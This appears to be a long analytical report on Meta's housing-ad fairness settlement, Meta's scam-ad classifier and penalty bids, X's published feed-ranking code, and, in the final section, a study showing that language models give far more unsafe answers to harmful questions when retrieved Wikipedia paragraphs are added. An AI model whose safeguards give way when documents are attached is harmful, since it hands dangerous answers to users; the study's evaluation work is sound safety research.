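The settlement's variance metric is based on impressions rather than the number of people reached. If a housing ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions. With a target of 50% each, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men learned about the home. The researchers recommend measuring the number of people reached in each group instead.

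An ad can also reach the target by losing part of its audience. In the lumber example, the ad wins 500 of 1,000 men's slots and 125 of 1,000 women's. If Meta quadruples the bid for women, the ad wins 500 of each, though a fixed budget may not cover the extra cost. If Meta instead cuts the bid for men to a quarter, the ad wins 125 of each. Both changes reduce the variance to zero if the target is 50% each, but with the second, no additional woman sees the ad. The job advertiser's correction for Ana and Ben had the same drawback.

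The researchers found signs of this in the six tests of the hair-product ad. In four, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group's audience shrank substantially without a corresponding gain for the other. This is a small sample from one ad, but the settlement does not prevent such an outcome. Upturn (2025), an advocacy group whose staff helped write the 2019 study, makes the same criticism and notes that total impressions may fall.

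The third criticism is that Meta could meet its coverage targets while leaving the ads with the most impressions uncorrected. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much toward the targets as one with a million, and the final target of 81% for race allows 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit. To see how much this could matter, the researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions, while a random 19% accounted for about 19%.

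The calculation shows what the settlement permits but doesn't establish what Meta did, and it assumes that spending on housing ads is as unequal as spending on political ads. Guidehouse already has the data to check, because Meta gives it the number of impressions for every ad. The researchers suggest that Guidehouse compare the sizes of ads that meet the limits with those that miss them, and that future settlements set separate targets for small and large campaigns.

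### Splitting the budget

The researchers tried a simpler method to find out whether a fairer audience has to be a smaller one. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared this with a single $20 campaign under VRS, again in 36 tests. Splitting the budget reached more people in the great majority of cases for each group (Black, white, female and male), and at a lower cost per person.

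Fairness therefore doesn't require the extra cost of VRS. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If it costs twice as much to reach a woman as a man, spending $10 on each sex will reach only half as many women as men. The researchers present the method as a comparison, not a finished replacement.

Meta would also have to do the splitting, because the settlement bars it from letting housing advertisers target people by sex or race. It already estimates people's sex and race for VRS, and it offers advertisers tools that automatically divide a budget among campaigns. The researchers also suggest forbidding VRS from reducing an ad's total impressions, changing the auction's pricing so that Meta bears part of the cost, and letting users turn off personalisation for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The paper includes no response from Meta.

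### Ads outside the settlement

The settlement covers only housing, but in July 2023, in an addition to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company announced plans to extend VRS. It later applied the system voluntarily to employment and credit ads, without publishing any targets for them. The researchers tested this by declaring the hair-product ad in different ways:

| Declared as | Black share of the audience |
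|---|---|
| Nothing | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance stayed above 10% for employment and credit. The test used one ad on three audiences, so it doesn't show how VRS treats real job ads. But it is a reason not to assume that housing results carry over to other categories that use a system of the same name.

Education ads are not in any category that triggers VRS. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, a 2024 audit by three of the four researchers (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann), had found evidence of racial bias in the delivery of these ads. In the later tests, the team declared two education ads as housing ads, and the racial variance fell below 10% every time, so VRS can evidently correct such ads.

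The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. If the agreement expired on schedule, it no longer obliges Meta to run VRS or meet the targets. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the supervision ended or whether Meta still uses VRS. The last reviewer's report on the department's page about the case covers May to August 2024, although the agreement called for one every four months. A copy of Meta's help page that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in September 2026 still refers to special rules for housing, employment and financial ads. These rules also limit targeting, so the page doesn't show that Meta still corrects delivery.

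## Meta's scam-ad threshold, penalty bids and personalisation

The housing settlement did not address fraud, which Meta handles with other components. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described them in November 2025, using leaked internal documents. Before each auction, a classifier estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if the estimate is at least 95%. If the estimate is lower but the advertiser still seems suspicious, the ad can compete at a higher price. A personalisation system also predicts who will respond to the ad, and people who have clicked on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

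### A ban at 95% certainty

An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 advertisers one of three scores:

| Estimated chance of fraud | Advertisers | Scammers | Honest advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 686 |

With a threshold of 95%, Meta would ban 97 of the 271 scammers (36%) and 3 honest advertisers. With a threshold of 75%, it would ban 257 scammers (95%) and 43 honest advertisers. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases. A high threshold helps protect small businesses from wrongful bans that can cut them off from their customers, but it leaves most of the scammers in this example free to advertise.

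Meta has also tolerated advertisers that its systems had flagged. Reuters reports that a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and that some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500. If an automated system flagged an ad bought through one of Meta's 11 large Chinese agency partners, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which might take days or never happen. Meta staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

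Meta's written policies also limit which scams the classifier can catch. When Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the policies. The others included ads for fake concert tickets and for jobs at companies the advertisers falsely claimed to represent. A classifier that enforced the policies perfectly would have let these ads through.

Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026. Its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that Meta can adjust the threshold to hit revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has not yet proved it, and quotes no document to support it.

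### A higher price for suspects

In 2024, Meta began applying "penalty bids", which make suspected scammers pay more to win an auction. Reuters does not report the size of the penalty or the exact formula. Suppose that a clean ad and a suspected scam each bid 2.00 for a response, that Meta counts the scam's bid as only 1.33, and that their quality scores are equal. The bid times the predicted probability of a response then decides the auction:

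| Ad and viewer | Bid that counts | Probability of response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ad, any viewer | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| Suspected scam, viewer who has never clicked on one | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Suspected scam, past clicker | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.133 |

The penalty stops the scam ad from reaching the viewer who has never clicked on one. The viewer who has clicked before still sees it, because the penalty cuts the bid by a third while the click history doubles the predicted response. Meta would have to count the bid as less than 1.00 to keep the ad from that viewer too. In this example, the penalty therefore reduces how many people see the scam ad, but those who still see it are the most likely to respond.

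The penalty also raises Meta's income from each remaining response, if the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. To match the clean ad's value for a past clicker, the scammer has to bid about 1.50 with the penalty instead of 1.00, because Meta counts only two thirds of the bid. Reuters describes the same trade-off, in which Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, offsetting some of the lost revenue.

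Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after Meta introduced them showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties did not increase Meta's total income, although critics have portrayed them as a surcharge on fraud. Santa Clara County argues that Meta should reject these ads instead. In the example with 1,000 advertisers, rejecting everyone with a score of 80% would stop 160 scammers and 40 honest businesses.

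A fall in user reports is weak evidence of a fall in harm. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions this evidence because Meta found in 2023 that it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid scam reports. Those reports were about messages from fraudsters rather than ads, but people who get no response may stop reporting either. Penalty bids could also reduce reports more than they reduce losses if the remaining scam ads go mainly to people who find them convincing, since fewer viewers would recognise and report them.

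### More scam ads for people who click

The county's complaint quotes Meta's description of Andromeda, the retrieval system that narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand for each user before ranking. Meta personalises both retrieval and ranking, so after someone clicks on an ad for a fake cryptocurrency investment, similar ads may become more likely to be retrieved for that person and to win the ad auction.

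As with the lumber ad, the response model may be perfectly calibrated when this happens, if people who have clicked on one scam really are twice as likely to click on another.

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) provide independent evidence on delivery in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*. They collected the desktop ads that 132 US users each saw during three months between November 2021 and September 2022, and classified more than 32,000 of them. Problematic ads made up 10% of what the median participant saw, but some participants saw them over three times as often. Older people saw more deceptive ads and more clickbait. Advertisers had set no specific targeting for 22% of the problematic ads. Differences between demographic groups persisted among untargeted ads, so Facebook's delivery system must have contributed to them.

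The study's definition of "problematic" also included clickbait and ads on sensitive subjects such as gambling, so the 10% is not a scam rate. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues also did not compare people who had clicked on scams with people who had not, so the claim about past clickers still rests on Meta's own documents.

Meta's tools for writing ads can strengthen the effect, because a system that selects wording for its response rate will raise the predicted response to a scam just as it would for an honest product. Horwitz tested the tools by placing ads that promised a wildly improbable 10% weekly return. Meta's AI offered ten variants, one of which invited viewers to "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system". If he had accepted, Meta would have tested all the variants and moved his budget to the most successful. He declined, and his original ads reached more than 20,000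 users.

### What the internal estimates measure

In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. That would be about four per person for the 3.56 billion daily users Meta reported more recently. Nobody outside Meta can calculate what share of all ads these were, because Meta does not disclose how many ads it shows.

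Meta also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to give it.

The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a Meta manager, estimated at a London conference in February 2026 that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of 2024 revenue. She said the 10% figure also covered suspicious ads and honest ads that scammers seemed to have copied. On revenue of $164.5 billion, her range is $4.9–6.6 billion. Annual revenue from the higher-risk ads was about $7 billion in the leaked documents, so the two accounts differ much less on clear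 scams than on the wider category.

Meta's internal targets were to reduce the wider category to 7.3% of revenue by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. As the county points out, the category's share can fall just because total revenue grows. Meta's revenue rose to about $201 billion in 2025, so if Meta met the first target exactly, the category's share fell by 28% but the revenue from it fell by only about 12%.

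Outsiders have tried to measure scam advertising by searching Meta's public Ad Library. In Japan, according to Reuters, Meta staff identified the searches that people used to find scam ads, ran them repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent results. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Stone said this was not misleading because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. But the clean-up concentrated on ads that those searches could find, so the results no longer represented what users saw.

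### An interaction failure and a business choice

The auction example is a failure of composition. The classifier correctly flags the advertiser, the penalty lowers the bid and the response model makes an accurate prediction, yet the past clicker sees the scam. Engineers could fix this without improving any of the models, for example by preventing clicks on suspected scams from raising the predicted response to similar ads. The scam would then be worth 0.067 for every viewer and lose to the clean ad. To detect the problem, they would have to measure scam-ad views separately for past clickers.

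Taiwan is a real example of components interacting. After it required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, Meta's delivery system showed the blocked ads more often in the other countries their advertisers had targeted. Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. In a test confined to Taiwan, the full reduction would look like a gain, although some of the harm had only moved elsewhere. Staff recognised this and wrote that verification would have to apply worldwide.

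Other evidence points to deliberate choices. Meta estimated that worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and at the time chose to adopt it only where the law required. In 2024, it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more instead of banning it, though it says it later cut ties. Meta already knew about the violations, so a more accurate classifier would have made no difference.

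Meta's broader treatment of Chinese advertisers raises the same issue. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

A reported limit on enforcement is the clearest sign of a business choice. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake counted toward the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

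If the limit did bind, a better classifier would have helped very little. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. If 90% of the revenue that the team blocked came from real scams, it could remove $121.5 million of scam revenue before reaching the limit. With a perfect classifier it could remove $135 million, only 4% of the $3.5 billion. Other ads would fill some of the empty slots, so the true figure would be higher. If they recovered half the lost revenue, the team could remove $270 million with a perfect classifier, or 8%.

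The documents therefore support both readings. Better classification would push more scammers above the 95% threshold, but people at Meta would still have to decide how many honest advertisers they are willing to block, how much revenue they are willing to lose, and what to do about a large customer they know breaks the rules.

### Verification, lawsuits and regulators in 2026

Meta has since changed its position on verification. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses. The verified share was 55% in 2024. The change should help, because unverified advertisers in Taiwan had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. However, the county's complaint cites research by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 63 scam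 advertisers that had passed Meta's authorisation process for political ads and had spent $49 million in total.

The announcement mentions neither the 95% threshold nor penalty bids. Meta also said it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Like Meta's precision figures, these numbers do not show how many scams it missed.

Several lawsuits draw on the leaked documents, so they do not independently confirm Reuters' findings. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* notes that the Consumer Federation of America had also relied on the documents before the county did. Penalty bids may help the plaintiffs' case, because Meta can apply one only to an advertiser it already suspects.

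So far, the courts have paid more attention to Meta's ad-writing tools. In March 2026, a federal judge let investors in a penny-stock scheme proceed with a proposed class action against Meta. The company had invoked Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what others post. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), the defence failed at this stage because the investors had sufficiently alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI.

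B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026) reports that in August another federal judge ruled that Meta had destroyed data or allowed it to be erased in a case brought by the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest. Scammers had used Forrest's image to promote bogus investments. Cyber Daily says the judge will tell the jury to assume, for each missing record, that Meta's tools helped create the ad. Neither ruling decides whether Meta is liable.

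On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. The Commission said millions of these ads had appeared billions of times in the European Union. Meta "firmly" rejected the preliminary findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

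The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. In the leaked documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, so a large fine could change how much enforcement it considers worthwhile. The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification, easier reporting and better reviewer training. They do not specifically mention penalty bids or the personalisation that shows more scams to people who have clicked on one.

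## X's published feed code and what outsiders can check

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's demotions and Meta's penalty bids comes from leaked documents, but X publishes much of the code for its For You feed in xAI's x-algorithm repository on GitHub. X released the first version on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, promising updates every four weeks. Large updates followed on 15 May and 13 August, and X has released several smaller ones since.

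Outsiders can see how X's components fit together, including the order of the stages and the serving weights in use, but not the trained models whose predictions those weights multiply. They can therefore check some claims about X's rules, but very few about what its users see.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

X (2026) describes the pipeline in the repository's introduction, which in May listed these steps:

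1. Two main sources supply candidates. One, Thunder, holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix, uses a two-tower network to search for posts by everyone else.
2. Early filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain words or come from accounts the user has muted or blocked.
3. A ranker adapted from Grok, xAI's language model, predicts how likely the user is to take each of many actions, such as liking, replying or reporting.
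4. The system combines the predictions into a weighted sum.
5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.
6. It selects the posts with the highest scores.
7. A visibility filter removes selected posts that are deleted, spam, violent or gory.

The August release added numbers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that code written with the help of AI, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones approach a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The system can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about 15th place.

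X says in the introduction that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, and that the Grok-based model does "all the heavy lifting". This is hard to accept for the pipeline as a whole, because the August code includes weights, discounts and a bonus that people chose. The bonus quadruples the weight on a predicted reply when the user and the author follow each other and the post is an original.

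Ad placement can change the order of posts again. The default ad-placement code separates posts suitable to appear beside ads from those that are not, and may rearrange ordinary posts so that each ad has suitable neighbours. An audit of the ranker's scores would therefore not show exactly how much exposure each post receives.

### A safety check after ranking

The visibility filter runs last, so the ranker selects posts by predicted engagement without access to the filter's results. If 10 of the 50 selected posts break the rules and the filter catches nine, the one it misses stays where the ranker put it, which could be first place.

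Moving the same filter to the start would not solve this, because it would catch the same nine posts and miss the tenth, which the ranker would still put first. A ranking score that takes account of doubtful cases would help, so that a post the filter nearly removed drops a few places.

A late check covers 50 posts instead of thousands, so X could use a slower and more accurate one. The system also reuses scored posts for up to three minutes when a user refreshes the feed, and a late check could catch a post that received a label after the ranker scored it. But if the filter removes an author's top post for breaking the rules, the author's next post still keeps the 37.5% score reduction it received for being second. And if the filter removes more than 15 of the 50 posts, fewer than 35 remain.

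Accounts of the August code disagree about whether safety checks run before or after ranking. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) describes a safety filter that posts must pass before X scores them for people who don't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* places the visibility checks after ranking, where X had them in May. Some safety decisions affect scores directly. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post by Clayton Bax, found that X's detector of coordinated reply spam both labels a reply and sets its ranking score to zero.

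X also applies stricter rules to recommended posts than to posts from accounts the user follows. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 checks. One of them uses a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also produces more false alarms. X may reasonably not want to hide posts people asked for, but the classifier's test result is then a weaker guide to how much spam users see in the feed. If the classifier flags 95% of spam, and half of all spam views would come from followers, this check prevents at most 47.5% of those views.

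The reply-spam detector also has gaps in its coverage. Bax found that it ignores replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. A language model flags possible spam, and fixed rules then discard many of these flags, for example when the person who started the thread has already replied to the suspected account. These rules protect honest users, but a test of the language model alone would overstate how much spam X acts on.

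### How a likely report lowers a score

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights in the August code of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. X added a comment to the code the next day to explain this, because many people had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X says a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence.

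Here is an invented example with two posts and six of the actions. The weights are X's, but the probabilities are hypothetical:

| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Points | Angry post: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Block author | −31.2 | 0.01% | −0.003 | 0.05% | −0.016 |
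| Mute author | −58.8 | 0.01% | −0.006 | 0.03% | −0.018 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.017 | | 0.030 |

The angry post ranks first because its extra replies add more to its score than the expected annoyance subtracts. The formula gives an angry reply the same five points as a friendly one. This is consistent with a Stanford-led study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which found that X's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest.

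If the predicted chance of a report rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the angry post's score falls to 0.007 and the calm post ranks first. The ranking depends on whether the model can distinguish these two probabilities, which nobody outside X can test without the trained model.

Predicted reports are also a weak substitute for a safety filter because they depend on the viewer. The predicted chance of a report on a post that insults a minority may be high for most people but almost zero for those who enjoy such posts. The post's score then stays high for that second group, much as scam ads keep reaching people who click on them. Antipov notes that, according to X, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted, and counts towards ranking only if that person saw the post in the home feed. This limits organised campaigns to bury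 a post, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that mass reports might still influence training or moderation.

The public code lets outsiders follow changes to the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. "Not interested" was therefore weighted as heavily as about 86 likes in August and 79 in December, so the penalty shrank relative to likes, although Mick presents it as harsher. The weight on a report stayed at −234, so its equivalent in likes fell from 468 to about 331. The penalty for "not interested" did grow relative to replies, whose weight appears to have stayed at 5.

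X may now penalise dislike more for posts that attract replies and less for posts that attract likes. It may instead have adjusted the weights to offset a change in the models, in which case the ranking might hardly have moved. Outsiders can't tell from the weights alone whether the objective has drifted or the new weights prevent it from drifting.

### Posts with links

Publishers have long complained that X hides posts with links to other websites. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* offers an explanation based on the early releases. The ranker predicted clicks in general, with no separate prediction for opening an external link. People who leave X to read an article don't like the post or reply to it. The ranker would learn that posts with links get fewer reactions and rank them lower, even without a rule against links.

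The first part of this explanation no longer holds. The May list of predicted actions had no separate entry for links, but the August code gives opening a link a small weight of 0.2. A 5% chance that the user opens the link adds as much to the score as a 2% chance of a like.

The rest of the explanation can still be right. Suppose a post without a link has a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Ignoring other actions, its score is 0.080. With a link, those chances fall to 4% and 0.6%, and the user has an 8% chance of opening the link. The score is then 0.066 (0.020 from likes, 0.030 from replies and 0.016 from link opens), which is 17.5% lower even though X gives points for opening the link.

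X's staff describe nearly the same mechanism while denying that they penalise links. Roboin's *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?* (2025) reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed the lower reach on readers who open a link and forget to like or reply, which leaves the system without a clear signal. Jay Baxter, an engineer at X, added that posts with links get fewer likes even without a penalty. X began testing a design that keeps part of the post on screen while people read the linked page. If the design works, posts with links could gain reach without any change to the ranking code.

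Musk has since said that X stopped penalising links more than a year ago. PPC Land's *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* notes that this is hard to verify, because a pattern the model has learned has no on/off setting that outsiders could look for. Outsiders can now watch at least one such setting. In the December release, Mick found code that X had turned off, which would take 70% off the score of posts by unfollowed accounts if the posts got far more link clicks than usual or more than seven reposts per 100 likes.

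The published code is enough to reject the claim that X doesn't predict link clicks. To measure how much links reduce a post's reach, a researcher would need the model's predictions or an experiment with matched posts.

### What X leaves out

*What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August release, lists the parts of the system X withheld: the trained weights of the live model, the instructions given to the Grok classifiers, the ad auction, the code that assembles a user's history, and several thresholds, which X replaced with 9.99. Antipov reports that the release includes the code X uses to train and run Phoenix in production. That code can't reproduce the production model's behaviour without the trained weights. According to Bax, the model X supplied is a much smaller demonstration version of about three gigabytes.

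X says it left out the classifier instructions to make the system harder to game. This is a fair concern, since spammers with access to the instructions could test messages against them. But the omission also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the classifiers flag honest users, or whether they flag honest users with some dialects or political views more often than others.

| Claim about the feed | What an outsider would need to test it |
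|---|---|
| People rarely see rule-breaking posts | A labelled random sample of views |
| The ranker serves different groups equally well | The live model, and data on its users |
| Spam labels rarely hit honest replies | The classifiers' instructions and thresholds, with labelled replies |
| Ads reach men and women in similar proportions | The ad auction, or delivery figures by sex |
| The live feed runs the published code | Access to X's servers |

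Even the published parts of the code don't always show what is running. Since November, X has had labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says it doesn't count predicted replies to such posts towards their ranking. Mick found that the December code looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but the last switch, inside the ranking step, is missing from the repository. He thinks the switch is on. With it on, a post by someone the user follows back could lose up to 20 points for each unit of reply probability, so the feed may differ considerably depending on a setting that nobody outside X can see.

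*馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the published code. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, cautions that X's earlier offers of transparency fell short. The outside review would answer only the last question in the table.

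Researchers argue in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the January release doesn't offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works now. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research and other specialists, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, objected that an AI model fills most of the feed and that nobody outside X knows what data it relies on.

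X has had a stronger claim to openness since August, when it added the real weights and the filtering rules to its published code. No other major social network publishes as much. Keith Coleman of X hopes that outsiders will also submit improvements. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) quotes him as wanting the algorithm to be "not just visible to the public, but also, like ...". Bax calls the release real progress, but says it is still not enough to determine what a user will see.

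X also began piloting Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach in the past month. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Bax shows that accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international bodies, are exempt from the reply-spam label but can still have their replies demoted. X can set the score of such an account's reply to zero, and the tool would show no label for it.

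### Evidence from real feeds

Researchers can study the whole pipeline without any code by examining the posts it delivers. In one method, an auditor creates test accounts that differ in a single respect, such as which politicians they follow, and records the posts each one receives. Any consistent difference must come from the pipeline as a whole, including the withheld parts. But test accounts have short, artificial histories, and X's ranker relies heavily on history, so the results may not hold for people who have used X for years.

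Experiments with volunteers avoid that problem. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises one with nearly 5,000 X users, published in *Nature* in February 2026. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the For You feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the For You feed made people's political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted when people went back to the chronological feed, probably because they still followed accounts they had added while using the For You feed.

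Reading the code would not have revealed this effect, because none of the published weights refers to politics and the effect works through users' own decisions about whom to follow, which then change what Thunder supplies. But the experiment took place before X introduced the Grok-based ranker, so it doesn't establish how the 2026 feed behaves. It also concerned opinions and didn't measure how much rule-breaking content people saw.

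A third approach changes the feed itself. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the posts a platform sends and reorders them before they appear. Researchers can show different orders to randomly chosen groups and measure how a new ranking rule affects them, without needing the platform's permission. The extension can move or hide posts that the platform selected, but it can't recover posts that retrieval missed, and it usually doesn't work in phone apps.

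The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a research project on alternative rankings, has led to MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky see how their feed works and change it (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). Bluesky allows outsiders to build feeds on its data, so researchers can test a complete ranking system of their own there, while on X they can only reorder the results of X's system.

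### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union can demand information that volunteers could not collect. The act sets extra duties for platforms, such as X, that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks that their services, including recommender systems, create for society, and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks. These duties concern the effects of the whole service, so they address system-level properties more directly than any release of code.

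Other articles give rights to users. Bax explains that a platform must describe the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, publish error rates for its automated moderation, and give reasons when it restricts a post. Demotion and shadow banning count as restrictions under the law, so if X sets the score of an EU user's reply to zero, the user should in principle receive an explanation, which users in most other countries have no right to.

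None of these provisions requires a company to publish its source code, model weights or classifier instructions, so X did not break them by withholding the instructions. But Bax notes that the articles on transparency contain no exception for information that could help people game the system. The closest exception lets a platform ask for changes to a researcher's data request if granting it would create a serious security vulnerability.

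In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, citing X's blue check marks, its ad archive and its obstruction of researchers seeking public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026. If X carries out the plan, independent audits of the feed should become easier.

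A separate investigation concerns the recommender itself. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and extended them in January 2026 to cover the move to a Grok-based system. Bax said the investigation was still under way in August, and the Commission appears to have made no decision on the recommender by early December. It has moved faster against TikTok. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it preliminarily found in November 2026 that TikTok had broken the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender, a charge about the feed as a whole.

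## Aligned language models combined with retrievers, audiences and ads

Language models now do several jobs in and around ranking systems. They classify spam for X, write ads for Meta's customers and answer questions in assistants that also carry ads. Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is part of alignment, and then test it. A typical test sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many answers a judge, often another model, labels unsafe. The input contains no web pages or ads, and no audience rewards the model for its answers.

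A finished product can differ from this test in three ways. A retriever adds documents to the model's input, an advertiser may add promotional text to that input, and after the test a company may train the model further on what audiences choose.

### The same questions with Wikipedia attached

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input. This reduces factual mistakes. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether it also makes answers safer, using 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, then again with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

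Most of the models gave many more unsafe answers with the documents. Llama-3-8B was one of the safest without them, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all 16.

Harmful material in Wikipedia explains only a small part of this. An and colleagues found that just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. Models often answered unsafely even when the documents were safe:

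| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B had the same safety score on the standard test, which uses no documents. When given safe documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers about 11 times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that compared them only on the standard test would have missed this difference. The test still had some value, because models that were safer without documents were mostly safer with them too.

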